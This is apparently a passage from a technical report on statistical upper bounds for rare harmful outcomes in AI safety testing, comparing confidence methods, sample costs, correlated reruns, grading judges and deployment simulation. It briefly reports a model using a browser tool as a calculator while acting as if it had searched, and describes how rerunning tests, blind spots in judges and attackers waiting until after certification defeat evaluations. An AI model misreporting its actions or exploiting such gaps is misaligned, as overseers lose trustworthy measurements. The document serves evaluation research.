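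For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, three stages each contributed a factor of 0.1, giving 0.001. About a third of the prompts in the final sample produced replies that reached 20,000 tokens, and multiplying that fraction by 0.001 gives the probability of 0.000335 reported earlier. The whole run took 3,700 evaluations. Direct sampling would have found about one such reply in the same number. Across ten open-weight and two frontier models, the method reached the target in every configuration, with estimates as low as about 0.0002.

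Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four configurations, running RARETRAP five times in each. In every configuration, RARETRAP's average estimate fell within the 95 percent interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events. The estimates also depend heavily on the prompts. Using a different model to supply the vocabulary for the random prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

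The method relies on milder results leading toward severe ones. It suits reply length well because prompts that get fairly long replies can be starting points for finding prompts that get very long ones. In the running example, 99 percent of losses are zero, so the first threshold could not separate the top tenth from the rest. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for ties, which can bias their estimates. Even without ties, making small changes to prompts that cause a loss of 1 might never produce a prompt that causes a loss of 1,000. Arief and colleagues' warning about undetected underestimates also applies to this family of methods. RARETRAP provides an estimate rather than an upper confidence bound.

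### Searching for a lower bound

Oversampling does save effort when the aim is to prove that a system is unsafe. In the example with leaks, 1,000 episodes with the unsafe copy are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the original's harm rate is above 0.000009. If the 1,000 episodes were run with the original instead, they would contain no harm about 90 percent of the time, which leaves a lower bound of zero.

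In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a lower bound on the probability of harm that involves no sampling error. They treat the model's possible replies to a single prompt as a tree that branches at every token. The model gives the probability of each branch, so the probability of a partial reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. Once a partial reply is harmful, they count every continuation as harmful too. The total probability of the harmful branches found therefore cannot exceed the true probability of harm, and it can only grow as the search continues.

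To find such branches quickly, the search favors partial replies that are likely and whose internal activations in the model are close to a "harmful" direction. If that direction is misleading, the search finds less, but the bound is still valid.

In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. Direct sampling and the search each had a budget of 1,000 tokens. At one setting, direct sampling found no harmful replies and gave a 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval from 0 to 0.052 for the probability of harm. The search raised the lower limit to 0.0000004 but left the upper limit, which is more than 100,000 times larger, unchanged. To lower the upper limit by searching, they would have to find harmless replies whose probabilities add up to almost 1, and with replies of up to 128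 tokens there are far too many to list.

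## Coverage and sample cost compared

The table gives the limits for the running example at 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05. Each test contains 99 ordinary losses and either zero or one loss of 1,000. In the last column, the test has no loss of 1,000 and the evaluators have set the cap ten times too low, at B = 100 or σ = 1. The true mean loss is 0.1099.

| Method | Assumption | Limit with no extreme loss | Limit with one | Coverage if the assumption holds | Limit if the cap is ten times too low |
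|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Finite variance, large sample | 0.0115 | 0.274 | 63% | No cap to set |
| Hoeffding | B = 1,000 | 12.25 | 12.35 | 100% | 1.23 |
| Empirical Bernstein | B = 1,000 | 0.87 | 1.24 | 100% | 0.099 |
| Betting half the capital | B = 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 100% | 0.070 |
| Gaffke | B = 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 100% | 0.040 |
| Median-of-means | σ = 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100% | 0.108 |
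| Catoni | σ = 10 | 0.255 | 0.331 | 100% | 0.034 |
| Pinelis-Utev | σ = 10 | 0.194 | 0.321 | 100% | 0.031 |

If the cap is ten times too low and no extreme loss occurs, every capped method except Hoeffding's gives a limit below the true mean. An extreme loss would rule out B = 100 but not σ = 1. If the evaluator keeps σ = 1, Catoni's method and median-of-means still give limits that are too low.

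A cap that is ten times too high errs on the safe side but makes most of the limits roughly ten times higher.

### Episodes needed for a margin of 0.05

At $100 per unit, a margin of 0.05 is $5 per episode, a little under half the true mean. To find the number of episodes, evaluators set the margin formula equal to the target Δ and solve for n. With ln(1/δ) = 2.996 and σ = 10, three of the calculations take one line each:

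$$n_{\text{normal}}=\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2=329^2\approx108{,}000$$

$$n_{\text{Catoni}}=2\ln\frac1\delta\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\right)=5.99\times40{,}001\approx240{,}000$$

$$n_{\text{median-of-means}}=\frac{32\,\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}=32\times2.996\times40{,}000\approx3.83\text{ million}$$

The empirical Bernstein margin has one term that shrinks as 1/√n and another that shrinks as 1/n, so the calculation needs a quadratic equation. With ln(2/δ) = 3.689, and a sample standard deviation equal to σ, the coefficients are

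$$a=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}=27.16,\qquad b=\tfrac73B\ln(2/\delta)=8{,}607.$$

Treating n − 1 as n, the condition is Δn − a√n − b = 0, which gives

$$\sqrt n=\frac{a+\sqrt{a^2+4b\Delta}}{2\Delta}=\frac{27.16+49.59}{0.1}\approx767.5,\qquad n\approx590{,}000 .$$

Gaffke's method has no such formula, but in the running example it behaves like an exact bound on the rate of extreme losses. A test of 170,000 episodes contains 17 extreme losses on average, and a count of 17 gives a 95 percent upper limit of 25.5 on the expected count. At 1,000 per loss, 25.5 losses would contribute 0.15 to the mean, which is 0.05 more than the 0.10 contributed by 17.

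| Method | Formula for n | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (no guarantee) | (1.645σ/Δ)² | 108,000 |
| Gaffke | Numerical | 170,000 |
| Pinelis-Utev with σ | Numerical | 213,000 |
| Catoni | 2 ln(1/δ)(1 + σ²/Δ²) | 240,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | ((a + √(a² + 4bΔ))/(2Δ))² | 590,000 |
| Sample mean with Chebyshev | σ²/(δΔ²) | 800,000 |
| Median-of-means | 32σ² ln(1/δ)/Δ² | 3.83 million |
| Hoeffding | B² ln(1/δ)/(2Δ²) | 599 million |

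The margins of the Gaffke, Pinelis-Utev and empirical Bernstein bounds depend on the data, so their figures assume a test that contains the expected number of extreme losses. The normal bound's coverage is still only about 91 percent at 108,000 episodes, although it appears to need the fewest episodes.

### When the ranking changes

The next table shows how many times more episodes a method needs after one change to the example.

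| Change | Normal | Catoni | Empirical Bernstein | Median-of-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin halved to 0.025 | 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 4 |
| B doubled | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| σ doubled | 4 | 4 | 2.6 | 4 |
| δ lowered to 0.0001 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

Catoni's advantage over empirical Bernstein depends on how well evaluators know σ. If the true σ is 10 but evaluators can justify only an upper bound of 16, Catoni's method needs about 614,000 episodes. Empirical Bernstein still needs about 590,000 because it uses the observed spread.

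The number of episodes needed also depends on the target. Suppose evaluators only want to show that the mean loss is at most 1, or $100 per episode, and the test contains no extreme losses. Catoni's method then needs about 620 episodes, Gaffke's 3,000, empirical Bernstein 8,700 and median-of-means 9,800. A variance cap helps far more than a range cap when the target is loose, because B = 1,000 allows a disaster in one episode out of 1,000, which σ = 10 rules out. At a margin of 0.05, Gaffke's method needs fewer episodes than Catoni's because the test then contains enough extreme losses to estimate their rate.

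Raising the confidence level increases the required number of episodes most for the plain sample mean. At δ = 0.0001, the sample mean needs 400 million episodes under Chebyshev's inequality, compared with about 12 million for median-of-means.

### What the episodes cost

One agentic test episode in 2026 costs from a few cents to more than a dollar. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) reports 1.8 to 7.6 cents per episode for four models run through paid interfaces on fixed radiology scenarios. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, and estimated the average token cost of an attempt at $0.19 for GPT-6.1 Sol, $0.83 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $1.10 for GPT-6 Astra.

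| Method | $0.03 per episode | $0.19 | $1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | $5,100 | $32,000 | $187,000 |
| Catoni | $7,200 | $46,000 | $264,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | $18,000 | $112,000 | $649,000 |
| Median-of-means | $115,000 | $728,000 | $4.2 million |

Longer tasks cost more. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which covers coding, web navigation, science and customer service, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. At that price, Catoni's 240,000 episodes would cost about $442,000.

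The ShellBench prices exclude grading, which can add substantially to the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one attempt to replicate a research paper in the PaperBench benchmark at about $400, plus $66 for a model to grade it. None of these figures includes the cost of writing the scenarios, and a test that needs 240,000 independent scenarios can't rely on people to write them by hand.

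### Repeated runs and shared scenarios

Running each scenario several times takes less work than writing new ones, but the extra runs provide less information because a scenario that is harmless on the first run is probably harmless on the second too.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this correlation for success on GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer with the help of tools. Across two models and three difficulty levels, the correlation between runs of the same question ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. They split the variance of an average over n questions with T runs each into two parts,

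$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between questions and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of one question. For a fixed total of nT runs, the second part is fixed and only more questions reduce the first. With 400 runs and a between-question variance five times the other, 100 questions run four times each give a standard error 68 percent lower than 10 questions run 40 times each.

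In ShellBench, most models made 45 attempts at each of 100 tasks, across different harnesses and effort settings. If GAIA's correlations applied there, one model's 4,500 attempts would give about as much information about a wider population of tasks as 130 to 310 independent attempts. Unlimited reruns of the same tasks would raise the upper figure only to about 330. This matters less for ShellBench's purpose of comparing models on the same tasks.

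To see the effect on an upper limit, suppose that in the running example one scenario in 1,000 is dangerous and causes the loss of 1,000 in a tenth of its runs. The overall probability of that loss is still 0.0001, and the correlation between two runs of the same scenario is about 0.1. Evaluators can compute a valid limit by averaging the losses within each scenario and treating the averages as independent observations. The table compares three ways of allocating 10,000 episodes.

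| Design | Chance of seeing no extreme loss | Gaffke limit if all runs are harmless | Catoni margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 scenarios, one run each | 37% | 0.30 | 0.245 |
| 1,000 scenarios, 10 runs each | 52% | 3.0 | 0.34 |
| 100 scenarios, 100 runs each | 90% | 29.5 | 0.83 |

Gaffke's limit depends on the number of scenarios alone, because B = 1,000 doesn't rule out a scenario in which every run ends in disaster. Catoni's margin grows more slowly, but only because the calculation assumes that the correlation is 0.1. The variance of an average over m runs is then

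$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{m},$$

or 10.9 for m = 100, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 26,000 scenarios. That is 2.6 million episodes instead of 240,000. The evaluators can't safely take the correlation from their own data, since 90 percent of tests with the third design contain no extreme loss at all.

In simulations of small tests by Bowyer and colleagues, confidence intervals based on the normal distribution had the wrong coverage for clustered questions, even with clustered standard errors, the usual correction.

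Kaur points out that a human expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the previous reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed.

### Several behaviors, and stopping at a good moment

Evaluators often test for many kinds of harm at once. If they want a 95 percent chance that ten limits all hold, the simplest method is to allow each limit an error probability of 0.005. For a margin of 0.05, Catoni's method then needs 424,000 episodes instead of 240,000, and the sample mean with Chebyshev's inequality needs 8 million instead of 800,000. Evaluators can use the same episodes for all ten behaviors. If they care only about the total harm, they can avoid the extra episodes by adding up the losses in each episode and computing one limit for the sum.

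Rerunning a failed test has a similar effect. Suppose a system's mean loss is just high enough to fail, and one valid test passes it by mistake 5 percent of the time. A developer who runs the test up to five times, with new episodes each time, and stops at the first pass gets a pass with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Anytime-valid bounds allow evaluators to stop early or continue, but not to discard a bad result and start again. They also have wider margins. At 10,000 episodes, the margin of the recommended Catoni-style sequence is twice the fixed-sample margin.

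### Judges that miss extreme losses

Large tests usually use a language model to grade the episodes. If this judge scores 10 percent of the losses of 1,000 as zero, the mean of the judged losses is 0.0099 + 0.09 = 0.0999, which is 0.01 below the true mean.

In a test of 10,000 episodes, the margin is much larger than an error of this size. With 6 million episodes, however, Catoni's margin is only 0.01, so the limit falls below the true mean in about half of tests, and more often in even larger tests. Evaluators who know the miss rate can correct for it by dividing the limit on the rate of extreme losses by the share of those losses that the judge catches. After 10,000 episodes with no detected extreme loss, this correction raises Gaffke's limit from 0.31 to about 0.34.

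A judge that fails to recognize one kind of disaster is more dangerous because it misses every disaster of that kind. If the judge in the running example never detects a loss of 1,000, Gaffke's limit after 100,000 episodes is about 0.04, just over a third of the true mean.

To bound the miss rate, evaluators need examples of extreme losses. If the judge catches all of 59 known cases, its miss rate is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, provided the cases resemble those in the test. Ordinary validation samples contain too few extreme losses. Koc and colleagues had people check individual grading decisions by ShellBench's judge. The reviewers agreed with 81 of the judge's 84 passes on safety criteria but only 10 of its 17 fails. Across safety and correctness criteria together, the judge passed 12 of the 76 that the reviewers failed. The researchers chose the sample to include both verdicts,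 so these figures don't estimate error rates across the whole benchmark, and they don't measure how often the judge misses rare disasters.

Asking the same judge to rate an item again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

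False alarms raise the upper limit on harm, which errs on the side of safety, but they can outnumber the real cases when the harm is rare. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human labels to estimate how often a judge catches real failures and how often it flags good replies. It then adjusts the passing threshold for a large set of judged replies, allowing for the uncertainty in both estimates. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless episode in 1,000 as a disaster, a test of 10,000 episodes with one real loss of 1,000 will also have about ten false alarms. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within 0.0001 would take around 100,000 human labels, so it is far less work for people to read the eleven flagged episodes, though this won't reveal disasters the judge missed.

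### Current test sizes and deployment simulation

The largest published suite that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, about one hundredth of the number that the better methods need for a margin of 0.05 in the running example. Kaur also examined nine public disclosures by leading developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the disclosures gave the information about clustering that readers would need to interpret those counts.

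OpenAI has come much closer to the required sample sizes with a method it calls deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove the last reply and have the new model write another. A model then grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of bad replies is the forecast for deployment. After release, the researchers grade real traffic in the same way. They used about 200,000 conversations from each of three earlier releases and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4.

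In the running example, a sample of 200,000 conversations would be enough for Gaffke's method, and 700,000 would also be enough for Catoni's and empirical Bernstein. But the graders record only whether a behavior occurred, so the results bound its rate, not the mean loss. If the behavior never occurs in 700,000 independent conversations, its rate is at most about 4.3 in a million. If one occurrence could cost $1 million, a mean loss of $4.30 per conversation would still be possible.

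Williams and colleagues also searched the GPT-5.4 traffic for unknown kinds of misalignment and found none. They calculate that the search would have caught any kind that occurred in at least 0.00286 percent of conversations, or about one in 35,000. This threshold is nearly seven times the simple rule-of-three limit because they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds, with an error probability of 0.005 for each, and assumed that the search was sure to detect a kind only if it appeared at least ten times. A kind must appear 20 times on average before the chance of fewer than ten appearances falls to 0.005, and 20 in 700,000 conversations is 0.00286 percent.

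OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Even at exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 independent messages would contain no case 37 percent of the time. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, which reintroduces the problems of importance weights.

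The forecasts also had errors that a confidence bound doesn't account for. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but one was off by a factor of about 21. GPT-5.4 was forecast to use a browser tool as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. If that forecast came from about 200,000 replies, it was based on three or four cases, and an exact 95 percent upper limit would have been 4 or 5 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which sampling more conversations wouldn't remove.

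### Harm that begins after the test

Every limit in this section assumes that the system behaves in deployment as it did in the test. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates what can happen when an attacker with lasting access to the system leaves it alone until evaluators certify it. Suppose that evaluators certify an unattacked system with probability at least 1 − γ and then stop checking for H episodes. If the attacker can raise the probability of a harmful event from p to v, the expected number of additional events is at least

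$$H(v-p)(1-\gamma).$$

With a million episodes, p = 0.0001, v = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, that is about 9,400 events. The certificate can still be statistically valid, because it describes the system during the test. A stricter test doesn't reduce the number if it certifies unattacked systems just as often. Reducing it requires continued monitoring or restrictions on what an attacker can change after certification.
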